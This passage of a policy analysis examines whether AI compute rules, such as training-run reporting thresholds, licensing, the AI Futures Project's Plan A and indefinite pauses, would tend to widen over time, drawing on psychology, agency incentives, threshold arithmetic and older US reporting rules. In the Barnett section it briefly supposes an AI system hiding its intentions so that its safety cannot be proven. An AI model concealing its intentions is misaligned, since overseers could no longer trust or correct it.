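- Who would hold those records, when must they delete them, and what must an official prove before seeing them?
- Could A's equipment do B's work after a software update, or would somebody have to replace it?
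- How many trained people would B need, and how many of them would A already employ?
- Which parts of B could an agency impose under the statute that creates A, without another vote?
- Do the contracts limit the use of customers' information to A's purpose?
- Why has B not passed already, and would A remove that reason?
- How could people evade A, and would those who dislike the evasion have the votes to tighten the rule?
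- Which supporters of B would be satisfied if A worked?

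## Checking whether it changes what voters, agencies and companies want

A first rule can make a wider one cheaper, or make people impatient with evasion, without changing anyone's basic opinions. It can also change those opinions, give officials a reason to ask for more power, or alter which groups are strong enough to win. These effects are harder for outsiders to check than who holds a register, but each would leave traces in opinion polls, agency records or lobbying. A critic who relies on one of them should be able to say which traces to look for.

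### Taking the law as a guide

In an attitude-altering slope, people infer from A's existence that the reasons for it are sound, and those reasons then count in favour of B. This inference can be a mistake, since bad laws exist, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* argues that it can also be sensible. Its example is a person who knows little about the drug peyote except that it is illegal. The person reasons that Congress probably consulted experts before banning it and is right most of the time, so peyote is probably dangerous. A voter who has never heard of FLOP might similarly infer from a law requiring developers to report large training runs that the runs are probably dangerous, which would make a licence sound like a reasonable precaution.

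A dispute over surveillance shows how an old decision can become a starting point that few people question. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let the government record, without a warrant, the numbers dialled from a telephone. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress considered similar tracking of people's email contacts and the web pages they visited. The two sides argued about how closely web pages resemble telephone numbers. Few people asked whether the telephone ruling had been right, or whether a practice that the constitution permits is also a good idea.

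How much A helps B depends on which reason people infer for A. The second part of The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph those who break traffic laws, and others that it may record anything people do in public. Only the second conclusion supports putting cameras on every street. Similarly, people could take a reporting law to mean that developers of exceptionally large models should tell the government about them, or that the government should know what people compute.

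A clear statement of purpose may not keep people to the narrow reading. One of the Supreme Court's three reasons for its telephone ruling was that callers do not really expect the numbers they dial to stay secret, partly because they see them on their bills. This reason did not apply to the internet, and it had disappeared from the debate by 2001. People also shorten famous phrases. Justice Holmes wrote that free speech would not protect a man "falsely shouting fire in a theater", but The Volokh Conspiracy found 333 news items with the phrase and only 72 that included "falsely".

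The Volokh Conspiracy suggests four conditions that make this slope more likely, and calls them plausible but unproven:

- Many voters, or a group large enough to decide the vote, have no strong opinion on the subject.
- Most voters weigh cases one by one and do not apply a firm ideology.
- The public trusts the legal system in that area.
- The subject seems complicated enough to leave to experts.

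Compute rules probably meet the first and last conditions. The third is less certain, because voters who think a rule is a favour to large AI companies will not take it as expert advice.

A pollster could test for this slope by asking people whether they support licensing before and after a reporting law passes, in places that adopt the law and places that do not. If the law changes attitudes, support for licensing should rise more in the places that adopt it, especially among people who had no firm view. If support rises equally everywhere, a common cause such as a widely reported AI accident is a better explanation. If support rose before the law passed, the change in opinion may have led to the law.

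Even when A changes people's minds, it may be because they learned something. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* gives the example of people who oppose a broad market in human organs until they see a limited one work well. An opponent of B can still reasonably support A if she doubts her view of B and expects that the evidence that persuades others would persuade her too.

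That assumes someone measures A's results honestly. Volokh warns that the people who evaluate a new law are often those who backed it, and that they may credit it with benefits that came from something else. If five years pass without an AI disaster, officials may credit the reporting law, although there might have been no disaster without it either. He suggests that opponents of B negotiate the terms of the evaluation while A is still under debate, when they have the power to insist on them.

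### When the wider rule starts to look moderate

Before a country has any compute rule, the main options might be no rule, a reporting requirement and licensing, which makes licensing the most extreme option. Once reporting is law, the main options might be reporting, licensing and a ban on the largest training runs. Licensing is now the middle option, although the licensing proposal hasn't changed.

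People tend to prefer a middle option. In one experiment that The Volokh Conspiracy describes, psychologists asked people whether a cheap or a mid-range camera was the better deal, and half chose the mid-range one. When a different group could also choose an expensive third model, the mid-range camera beat the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Mock juries have shown the same tendency.

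However, politicians compete over which options voters consider, whereas a shopper sees all the cameras on one page. The effect occurs only if someone seriously proposes the ban and "no rule" drops out of the discussion. The US repealed the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, which shows that "no rule" can remain an option even after a rule is adopted.

A survey could isolate the effect by asking half its respondents to choose between reporting and licensing, and the other half to choose among reporting, licensing and a ban. If licensing does better against reporting when the ban is included, this aversion to extremes is affecting respondents' choices. If the ban makes no difference, supporters of licensing will need another way to win people over. In a real legislature, one would also expect sponsors of licensing to call it a compromise and point to a stricter bill introduced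 by other members.

### Steps too small to fight

Volokh asks readers to imagine a proposal to ban .50-calibre rifles in a country that already bans some guns and allows others. Few people own such a rifle, and nobody claims the ban will do much good or harm. Most people would not care either way. They have limited time for politics and prefer to spend it on large changes. On small ones, they tend to follow politicians, newspapers or organisations they usually trust. Reporters also lose interest by the sixth or seventh step of a long series, and someone who fights hard over a minor change risks looking like an extremist.

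This tolerance for small changes does not require anyone to change their mind about B. Suppose an agency halves a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP every two years. Each change affects only a few more developers, but after four changes the threshold is 6.25 × 10²⁴, below the level at which the EU places additional duties on general-purpose models. A legislature that would have rejected the final figure at the start might never seriously debate any of the four steps.

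Some politicians have counted on this. Barbara Fass, the mayor of Stockton, California, supported the city's assault rifle ban and told ABC News that gun bans had "to go one step at a time". She said that by the time people noticed, the law would have gone further than the public consensus. Volokh quotes her but leaves open whether she was right about the voters. He also concedes that several small changes may sometimes provoke more total opposition than one large change.

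Voters who defer to trusted organisations will also oppose a small change when those organisations do, so this tolerance helps only the steps that the organisations support. It is also weaker among people who have a reason to watch for small changes. Groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association (NRA) exist partly to make their supporters care about small steps. A company that trains large models would notice if a lower threshold brought its next model under the rule. Students and hobbyists who rent a few chips would be less likely to notice a change in customer checks. Whitman and Rizzo note that organised groups can win incremental changes that less organised groups largely fail to notice.

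Researchers can test for small-change tolerance by asking people about the total change. If people ignored every step but object when they see the original and present rules side by side, they probably accepted the steps because each looked minor. If they approve of the total change, either their attitudes have shifted or they wanted the wider rule from the start. A fall in press coverage and public comments from one step to the next would also fit small-change tolerance, provided the steps were not becoming less important.

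Voters' tolerance of small changes can also combine with other slippery-slope mechanisms. If developers evade a reporting duty by splitting their training runs, a sponsor can present an extension of the duty as closing a loophole. Some voters will support it because they dislike evasion and others because the first law persuaded them, while the rest will hardly notice such a small change. The extension may then pass even though it would have failed if proposed at the start.

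### What the experiments show

Psychologists have studied how convincing people find slippery-slope arguments and whether people's categories actually widen. Only the second kind of study provides direct evidence that a slope exists.

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) argued in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* that the category-stretching in their experiment on protected regions helps to explain why people find slippery-slope arguments convincing. In further experiments, people found a slippery-slope argument stronger when the feared outcome was more probable and when they had put similar items in the same category. In a final study, people who were more confident in their categories found the argument more persuasive, though the strength of this correlation depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were. The correlation does not show that confidence caused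 the persuasion.

Persuasiveness also depends on the listener. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) reports 15 studies of who accepts slippery-slope arguments. In the first four, which had between 200 and 276 participants each, people rated arguments on non-political subjects, such as the claim that eating one cookie tonight would lead to eating ten tomorrow and gaining 15 pounds. More conservative participants rated the arguments as more logical or the outcomes as more likely. The standardised coefficients ran from 0.16 to 0.31, so political outlook accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in ratings. Political extremity made no reliable difference. Conservatives may be readier than liberals to accept a warning about compute rules, but this does not affect whether the warning is accurate.

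*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence of widening. In the first of its seven studies, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and judged whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. In other studies, this happened even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, or offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. When blue dots became more common, participants counted a narrower range of colors as blue.

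The last study is closest to the work of a regulator. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and they began to reject more of the borderline ones. The researchers report this change as an interaction in a regression (b = 5.10, with a 95% interval from 3.09 to 7.10). It is very unlikely to be chance, but the coefficient doesn't show how many more proposals the students rejected. FORRT, a group that promotes replication, lists the paper as a candidate for new tests in its *Prevalence-induced concept change*.

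If developers stopped proposing the most dangerous training runs, staff at an agency that reviews training runs could start to treat milder ones as dangerous and conclude that their work was as urgent as ever.

But the effect can reverse when people find out whether they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested 60 people online with coloured dots and analysed results from 51. Without feedback, participants widened their category of blue as blue dots became rare. When told after each dot whether they were correct, they narrowed it. In a pilot, the effect size was 0.6 standard deviations for the widening without feedback and 1.2 for the narrowing with feedback. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged shapes ranging from rounded to bumpy, gave similar results, except that those who had the feedback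 session first did not widen the category afterwards.

Officials who review AI projects seldom get feedback this clear. If they block a training run, they may never learn whether it would have been harmful. Court appeals could partly make up for this, since judges could tell officials when they have gone too far.

Researchers have also studied the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. In the classic 1966 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their lawns. About 17% of those asked outright agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. Meta-analyses, which pool results across experiments, have since found a much smaller average effect, and many of the individual experiments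 found none.

These experiments apply only partly to legislation. The householders had personally agreed to the first request, whereas most people living under a reporting law never agreed to it. The nearest parallel is a legislator who voted for A and wants to look consistent. The students judging dots and proposals worked alone for a short time, with nothing at stake and nobody arguing the other side. Unlike the students' judgments, a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP stays fixed even if an official's idea of a large run changes, although that change could affect the next threshold the official proposes. Drift is a greater danger where officials must look for "serious risk" or "suspicious use" and decide for themselves what that means.

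One could check an agency for drift by removing the dates from a sample of old files and having its current staff decide them again. If the staff reject cases that their predecessors approved under the same rule, the working definition has widened. If their decisions match the old ones, a rise in rejections must have another cause, such as riskier applications. For legislation in general, Volokh says that his analysis "cries out for empirical research" but that such research is hard.

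### Why an agency might want a wider rule

A new rule usually needs people to run it, and those people may come to want more of it. Volokh treats this as a change in political power, because a new agency's employees have a stake in its growth.

The economist William Niskanen offered the best-known version of this idea in 1971. In his model, officials seek larger budgets because pay, staff and prestige tend to come with them. Legislators cannot easily resist, because only the agency knows what its work costs. Suppose legislators value the first inspection of a data centre at about $100,000 and each further one at $1,000 less than the one before, while every inspection costs $60,000. They would ideally buy about 40, because any more would cost more than they are worth to them. But if the agency offers 80 inspections for $4.8 million or none at all, legislators have little reason to refuse,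 since 80 inspections are worth about that much to them, and the agency ends up at twice the ideal size.

Niskanen's model leaves out legislators' power to order audits, compare one agency's costs with another's, or refuse an all-or-nothing offer. Officials may also care more about interesting work or public policy than about the size of their budget. For example, the economist Alfred Kahn, who chaired the US Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s, campaigned to end the board's control over air fares and routes, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The model also assumes that an agency wants to do more of what it already does, so it gives more reason to expect extra inspectors for a reporting rule than to expect the move from reporting to licensing that a slippery-slope argument predicts.

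The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that governments gain powers during a war or depression and give up only some of them afterwards, so each crisis leaves the state larger than it would otherwise have been. For example, Congress made American employers withhold income tax from wages in 1943, during the Second World War, and they still do.

The United States did give up other wartime powers, ending nearly all rationing and most price controls within two years of the war's end. This doesn't contradict Higgs, who claims only that the retreat is incomplete, but it means we cannot use his theory to predict which powers will stay. It is also hard to prove that the crises caused the later growth, because governments were already growing before them and some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

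Officials who don't want a larger agency may also keep widening its rule, each time to avoid blame for the last failure. Suppose a journalist reports that a developer avoided the reporting duty by splitting one training run into five. Legislators will ask the agency why it allowed this, although nobody had praised it for the hundred runs that developers reported correctly. The agency's simplest defence is to propose counting related runs together. Developers then find another way round, and the agency extends the rule again.

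These explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What one would observe if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency wants a larger budget | It asks for more money and staff every year, including years without a scandal | It gives up duties, or turns down new ones that come with money |
| Powers gained in a crisis remain | New powers arrive in an emergency and stay in use after the danger has passed | The powers lapse, or grow just as fast in quiet years |
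| The agency fears blame for evasion | Each extension follows a publicised evasion and closes the route that the evader used | The extensions come before any evasion, or cover activities that nobody used to evade the rule |

The push often comes from outside the agency, from legislators or other departments. The agency's own officials may then resist the extension, because they have too few staff for their existing duties.

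Vague laws make all of this easier. According to Whitman and Rizzo, legislators sometimes write vaguely on purpose, to avoid settling their own disagreements, and leave an agency or a court to decide what the law means. Some consumer-protection laws let an agency choose between requiring information about a product and banning the product. If a compute law did the same, the agency's motives would matter a great deal.

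### How a rule changes the strength of its opponents

A first rule can help a wider rule pass by reducing the number of people who oppose the wider one. Volokh gives an example in which half of voters own guns. Owners oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, and everyone else supports it by 75% to 25%, so the ban loses by 47.5% to 52.5%. The legislature then requires costly safety classes for new buyers. Existing owners accept this because it does not affect them. Over the years, fewer people buy guns, and owners fall to 40% of voters. The ban would now win with 53%, although neither group has changed its views.

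The figures are invented, and they assume a large gap between the two groups and a large fall in ownership. They are most relevant to compute rules that would discourage ordinary people from running AI models on their own machines. If permits or paperwork put off new hobbyists, fewer voters would have a personal reason to oppose a licence for home hardware. Counting hobbyists before and after the rule would test this. If their numbers do not fall, or if the rule angers them into forming an association, the rule has not weakened the opposition.

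A rule can also strengthen a group that will later demand changes. Volokh's example is a law that legalizes marijuana but bans advertising it. Legal sales create a large industry, which can use its money, employees and friendly legislators to attack the advertising ban. Similarly, an industry that grows under a mild compute rule (A) could become better able to defeat a strict one (B). In that case, A would make B less likely.

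A group with money or numbers won't use them to fight a rule unless its members have a reason to. Suppose one rule costs ten companies $10 million a year each, and another costs 100 million users $2 a year each. The second rule costs twice as much in total, but a company can justify hiring lobbyists to save $10 million, while hardly anyone will write a letter to save $2. This is why concentrated industries, including chipmakers that lobby against export controls, usually resist regulation better than scattered users do.

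Some of the changes critics fear would therefore meet more resistance than others. Licences for the largest training runs would face a few rich and well-informed opponents. Rules that let officials see a little more of what cloud customers do would affect millions of people, each only slightly. Privacy groups can speak for those people, and cloud companies may too if they expect to lose customers. If the account is right, successive changes should fall mainly on unorganised users while companies win exemptions. If companies instead bear most of the new burdens and users keep their protections, something else is driving the changes.

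Large companies do not always resist regulation, because a costly rule can help them if it hurts their rivals more. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $50 million. The larger company may prefer this rule to no rule.

A duty that begins at 10²⁶ FLOP exempts most small developers, so its cost falls on the largest companies and gives their smaller rivals a slight advantage. To use regulation against these rivals, a large company would have to ask for a lower threshold, or for requirements that smaller companies find harder to meet. Lobbying records and testimony would show whether it had asked for either. General statements in favour of regulation are weak evidence of this motive, since a company may sincerely fear the technology or want one national rule in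 place of many local ones. If the large companies ask for a higher threshold or for lighter duties on everyone, they are probably not trying to burden their rivals.

### Momentum after a victory

Winning the first vote can make a movement look stronger. In 1991 the House passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure that the NRA opposed. Charles Schumer, then a congressman, announced that the NRA's hold on Congress was broken, and supporters of gun control began to talk about further laws. Volokh explains that legislators can only guess how many votes they will lose by opposing a movement, so they take a recent victory as a sign that it is powerful. Donors and volunteers also prefer a cause that has a chance of winning. A successful campaign also has paid staff, who may not want to lose their jobs and will look for a new proposal to support.

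If a reporting law created this kind of momentum, legislators who had avoided the subject would start to back licensing soon after the law passed, even though opinion in their districts had not changed. Donations to groups that favor licensing would also rise. Without momentum, the same legislators would continue to avoid the subject, and some of the law's supporters would consider the matter settled and move on to other causes.

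If critics block A to prevent momentum, a public that thinks something must be done may demand B instead. Volokh suggests a bargain that gives each side something. For example, a legislature could adopt a reporting duty for large training runs and relax another rule on AI developers in the same bill, so that neither side looks like the winner.

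## Checking whether technical progress forces the rule to widen

The mechanisms described so far all depend on people coming to want a wider rule or finding it easier to get one. Technical progress also puts pressure on compute rules, because a compute threshold is a fixed number while chips and algorithms improve every year. A rule that nobody amends will therefore gradually cover different developers and models from those its authors intended.

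### Why thresholds drift

Cheaper chips bring more developers above a fixed threshold. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in five years, so many more companies could afford it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by 2024. A legislature that wants to cover only the few largest developers therefore has to raise its threshold from time to time. It can also exempt runs that cost less than a fixed sum, as California's vetoed bill did.

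Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A run below the threshold may then produce a model as capable as those the legislature was worried about. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that current methods can add as much capability as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The legislature would have to lower its threshold to keep covering models with the same capability.

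Some researchers would make this adjustment automatic by defining the threshold in "effective compute", which corrects for better algorithms much as economists correct prices for inflation. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at 2023 efficiency would then fall every year in actual FLOP, and the rule would reach ever smaller runs without anyone voting to extend it. But researchers have not agreed on how to calculate effective compute, so whoever chose the formula would strongly influence how fast the rule widened.

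### How fast eight chips could close the gap

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so in a year eight H100s would perform

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²³ FLOP,

which is a thousandth of a 10²⁶ threshold. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $320,000, which a small company or a university department could afford.

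If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, this thousandfold gap closes in ln(1000) ÷ ln(r) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years for what now takes 10²⁶ FLOP | Years until eight H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 2.5 |

The run itself would then take up to another year. The middle column also gives the threshold a legislature would need after three years to keep covering the same capability.

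The right rate is very uncertain. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, a 2.5-fold fall each year, the gap would take about 7.5 years to close. The two faster rates in the table are assumptions that show how much the answer depends on the rate. For 2026, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a 40-fold yearly fall in the price of AI output. That figure can't be used as a rate for training, because it is based on the price of running models, which cheaper chips or competition between sellers can also lower.

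The table holds chip prices constant, but buyers will get more compute for their money each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year and chip prices fall by 30% a year, a budget of $320,000 would be enough after about 4.7 years instead of 6.3.

Other omitted factors would make the wait longer. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and common training methods need roughly 16 bytes for each parameter, so a model with more than about 40 billion parameters would not fit without slower workarounds. The owner would also need suitable data, and a year-long training run would have to succeed on the first try. The owner would probably depend on others to publish better algorithms, since researchers often find these by running many experiments on far more than eight chips. Progress may also slow long before it reaches a factor of a thousand. On the other hand, someone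 who starts from a published model and trains it further can skip most of the work.

The frontier, meaning the most capable models at any time, will also move. By the time eight chips can match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, large developers will have used the same algorithms on far more chips, and their models will probably be well ahead. That makes the eight-chip model less worrying if the concern is one company's lead over everybody else. It is less reassuring if the concern is a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because such a model is still dangerous after a better one appears.

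### Proposals that announce their own widening

Some advocates of compute limits have said from the start that the limits would have to tighten. In a 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on the compute used in any training run, which governments would lower as algorithms improved. The same year, in a submission to a United Nations advisory body, the advocacy group Campaign for AI Safety proposed a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* records, the group said governments could revise the figure "if models become smaller".

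Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in a proposal connected with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. They would make it illegal to own more than about eight H100 chips without monitoring. They don't claim to know that eight is the right number, but they reason that a limit set too low would hamper a few people's projects, while one set too high could lead to human extinction.

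They also want to ban research into more powerful AI, because better algorithms would eventually let people build it on whatever hardware the limit still allowed. A research ban is meant to keep r in the formula above close to 1, so that the hardware limit doesn't have to keep falling. But the rule would then cover what people may study and publish as well as what machines they may own.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that aims to hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It comes with a plan for moving in stages from present rules to the full agreement.

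Supporters of these proposals have already described the wider rule (B), so critics don't have to guess what it would be, and supporters cannot fairly ask the public to judge only the first year's limit. Critics still have to show that a legislature that adopted the first limit would lower it on schedule, since later legislators may find the next step too expensive or unpopular. The proposals are also weak evidence of where a reporting duty would lead if other people sponsor it for other reasons, even if Yudkowsky would welcome it as a first step.

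### What Plan A would do

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is more detailed than most such proposals. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan includes these rules:

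- Factories that make AI chips would register with the government and accept inspections.
- Customers who buy the chips would do the same, and would need permission to resell them.
- Data centres that host the chips would also register and accept inspections, and would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Eventually, software on the chips would let either country halt their work at any time.
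- Data centres that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run.
- After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They would have to publish the research behind their models instead.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), also by Alexander, explains how the two countries would use this system. They would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. They would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together over time for licensed developers. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

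For everyone else, the plan allows the rule to be extended to consumer chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Nobody could assemble that many in secret today, but it would become easier if production of consumer hardware grew enough. If production were on course to roughly double, governments might cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, require chips that could not train AI, or combine the two by capping only chips that can train AI. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s.

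Alexander stresses that no one would need a licence for a laptop. The rule would apply to manufacturers, though buyers might pay a higher price. This is much milder than the licence for personal hardware some critics predict, but it still extends a rule on AI chips to devices people have at home. The plan states the condition for this extension in advance, so the public could at least check whether it had been met.

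That condition is about the quantity of hardware, but better algorithms would also make consumer devices more useful for training. If the compute needed for today's frontier capability fell threefold each year, the share of today's devices needed to reach it would drop from 5–10% to about 0.2–0.4% in three years, even if production did not grow. The duty to publish research could speed this up, since anyone hiding chips could read the published papers. There are large practical obstacles to training on consumer devices, though. The largest successful training run spread across different sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

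The AI Futures Project treats technical progress as one reason not to wait too long. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that once researchers can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, neither country could be sure that the other was not hiding a few supercomputers. Some cheap measures could slow that progress, but stopping it entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". The plan is therefore to finish the safety work within a decade or two. In the meantime, it would extend monitoring to AI-driven industrial growth by confining that growth to special economic zones that all participating countries could watch.

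### Barnett's argument about an indefinite pause

If Plan A's supporters worry about what a long delay would require, a pause with no end date should be even harder to maintain. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that such a pause would need ever wider control. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would adopt legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date that held back, for more than ten years, AI that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

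He uses one estimate of how much computing the human brain does to argue that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of compute that cost around $1 million in 2023. Anyone who obtained a copy could then reproduce it cheaply and might be able to run it on a consumer device.

Hardware would keep getting cheaper too. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware ten times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase in about 7 to 10 years. Progress in algorithms would be even harder to control, because researchers can improve them through small experiments and share the results in papers. To stop this, governments would have to police what is normally free speech.

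Countries would also be tempted to cheat. Barnett compares AI to tax havens, which persist despite several international attempts to eliminate them because some countries profit from them. He expects the profits from advanced AI to be far greater, so an agreement would need very strong enforcement. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a "global police state", though he admits this is uncertain. *AI pause will likely backfire* cites his essay and makes a similar objection, that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

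Barnett also explains how a temporary pause could become indefinite. If regulators demand proof that a new system is safe, developers may be unable to supply it for decades, because the system might be hiding its intentions. Meanwhile chips would keep improving, so AI could advance very suddenly once the pause ended. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing, describes the same danger. Governments that foresee a sudden jump may extend the pause, and each extension would make the jump larger. Barnett considers this plausible but doesn't claim it is likely. He doesn't oppose all strict rules, and is sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful AI systems.

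### Replies to Barnett

One commenter on Barnett's essay replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian control. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That shows such governments are possible, but not that a democracy would become one to enforce a limit on AI. Barnett's argument, like Togelius's about home machines, still needs a political mechanism to explain why legislators would widen a failing rule instead of abandoning it. One such mechanism would be pressure from voters who won't tolerate evasion.

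Another commenter questioned the assumption that hardware would keep improving under a ban. Chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so a tenfold price increase might slow the hardware progress that was expected to offset it. This could keep the ban effective for longer, though it would not stop people from improving algorithms on existing chips.

How far the rule has to widen depends on how long the pause has to last. Suppose governments want to deny everyone a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year. After two years, they would have to forbid runs above 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what 880 H100s can do in a year at 40% utilisation. After ten years, the limit would be about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could exceed in seven weeks. Inspectors could enforce the first limit by visiting data centres, but to enforce the second they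 would have to know what was happening on almost every advanced chip in the world.

Supporters of a temporary pause can therefore accept much of Barnett's argument and still disagree with him about their own proposal. But both Plan A and the draft treaty depend on safety research to end the restrictions. Plan A's 2040 date is a forecast of when that research will succeed. If the research took much longer, governments would have to choose between tightening the limits and abandoning them.

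A third commenter compared a moratorium to a ban on nuclear tests that still lets laboratories study nuclear power. Governments could permit the kinds of AI that experts found safe, so the restrictions would shrink as knowledge improved and would burden ordinary users less. But the commenter wanted restrictions on dangerous systems to last forever, and better algorithms would still create pressure to widen those restrictions.

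Better defences could remove the need to deny a capability at all. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is the first that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Software companies could use it to find and fix them in the years before small groups can train their own version. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also says that a legislature could raise or abolish a threshold once adequate protection existed, or once models of that size had proved safe. This reply works best for dangers that defenders can fix quickly. Protecting a population against an engineered disease would probably take longer than repairing software.

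Governments may need to monitor only the frontier. New and unexpected abilities will often appear first in the most expensive models, and by the time smaller developers reproduce them, governments will have had a chance to study them. A rule for this purpose should raise its threshold as the frontier advances and stop covering older models.

### Which aims create the pressure

The pressure to widen the rule is strongest when a government wants to deny a capability permanently. Every improvement in algorithms makes the capability available to more people, so inspectors have to watch smaller clusters, and eventually home machines or research itself. A government that only wants a delay faces the same pressure until the delay ends. A narrow rule about one danger, such as biological weapons, can also come under this pressure, because the amount of help someone needs to make a weapon does not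 rise as the most advanced models improve.

A government that wants early notice of the most capable models has no such reason to extend its rule to weaker ones. Once it knows what models of a certain size can do, another report about a similar model adds little, so it can raise the threshold. It does not have to stop others from catching up. The 2.5 to 6.3 years in the table are a rough estimate of how long it has to prepare before small groups can build equally capable models.

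Officials may start with one aim and later adopt another. If an agency raises its threshold as more developers cross it, it is probably still seeking early notice. If it lowers the threshold because smaller models can now do what once required large ones, it has begun to track a fixed capability, and critics have better grounds to predict that the rule will keep widening.

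## Comparing with older rules that grew or shrank

Governments have used fixed numerical thresholds for decades, so there is a record of what officials do when a threshold becomes outdated. Both critics and defenders of compute regulation can easily quote selectively from past rules. Critics can cite the duty to build wiretap access into telephone networks, which US regulators extended to internet providers in 2005. Defenders can cite a rule that some government dropped, but individual examples don't show how often rules are extended or dropped.

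### How to choose the cases

A researcher should decide which rules count as comparable before finding out what became of them. Rules comparable to compute rules might be those that set a numerical threshold, cover a technology or service with many ordinary uses, and require people to report something or obtain a licence. The researcher then picks a country and a period, looks for every rule with those features, and follows each to the same end date. The list should include rules that nobody discusses because nothing happened to them.

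The researcher also has to define "wider" in advance. A rule can cover more people, require more information or give officials more power, and it may grow in one of these ways while shrinking in another. The starting date matters too, because a rule that later shrank may have been an extension of an older rule.

Four well-known US rules have most of these features. They did not come from a full search, and each differs from compute rules in some important way.

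| Rule | Threshold | Duty | Main difference from compute rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transaction reports | Dollars in a day | Banks report to the Treasury | Inflation, not technical progress, changes what the threshold covers |
| Computer export limits | A machine's speed | Exporters obtain a licence | They restrict only sales abroad |
| Encryption export limits | Length of the key | Exporters obtain a licence | Anyone can copy software, but not a chip |
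| Company-ownership reports | Staff and revenue | Companies report to the Treasury | They exempt large companies and cover small ones |

### Cash transactions over $10,000

US banks must report a customer's cash transactions when they exceed $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts the 2023 equivalent at about $72,880. Inflation has therefore extended the rule to much smaller transactions in real terms, without anyone voting for the change.

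Banks filed nearly all of the 9 million reports for 1992, and GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993) found that more than half concerned $20,000 or less. The yearly total rose from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. GAO thinks inflation may have contributed to this rise, but other things also changed, such as software getting better at spotting related transactions and some customers switching from cash to cards. A threshold that kept up with prices would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

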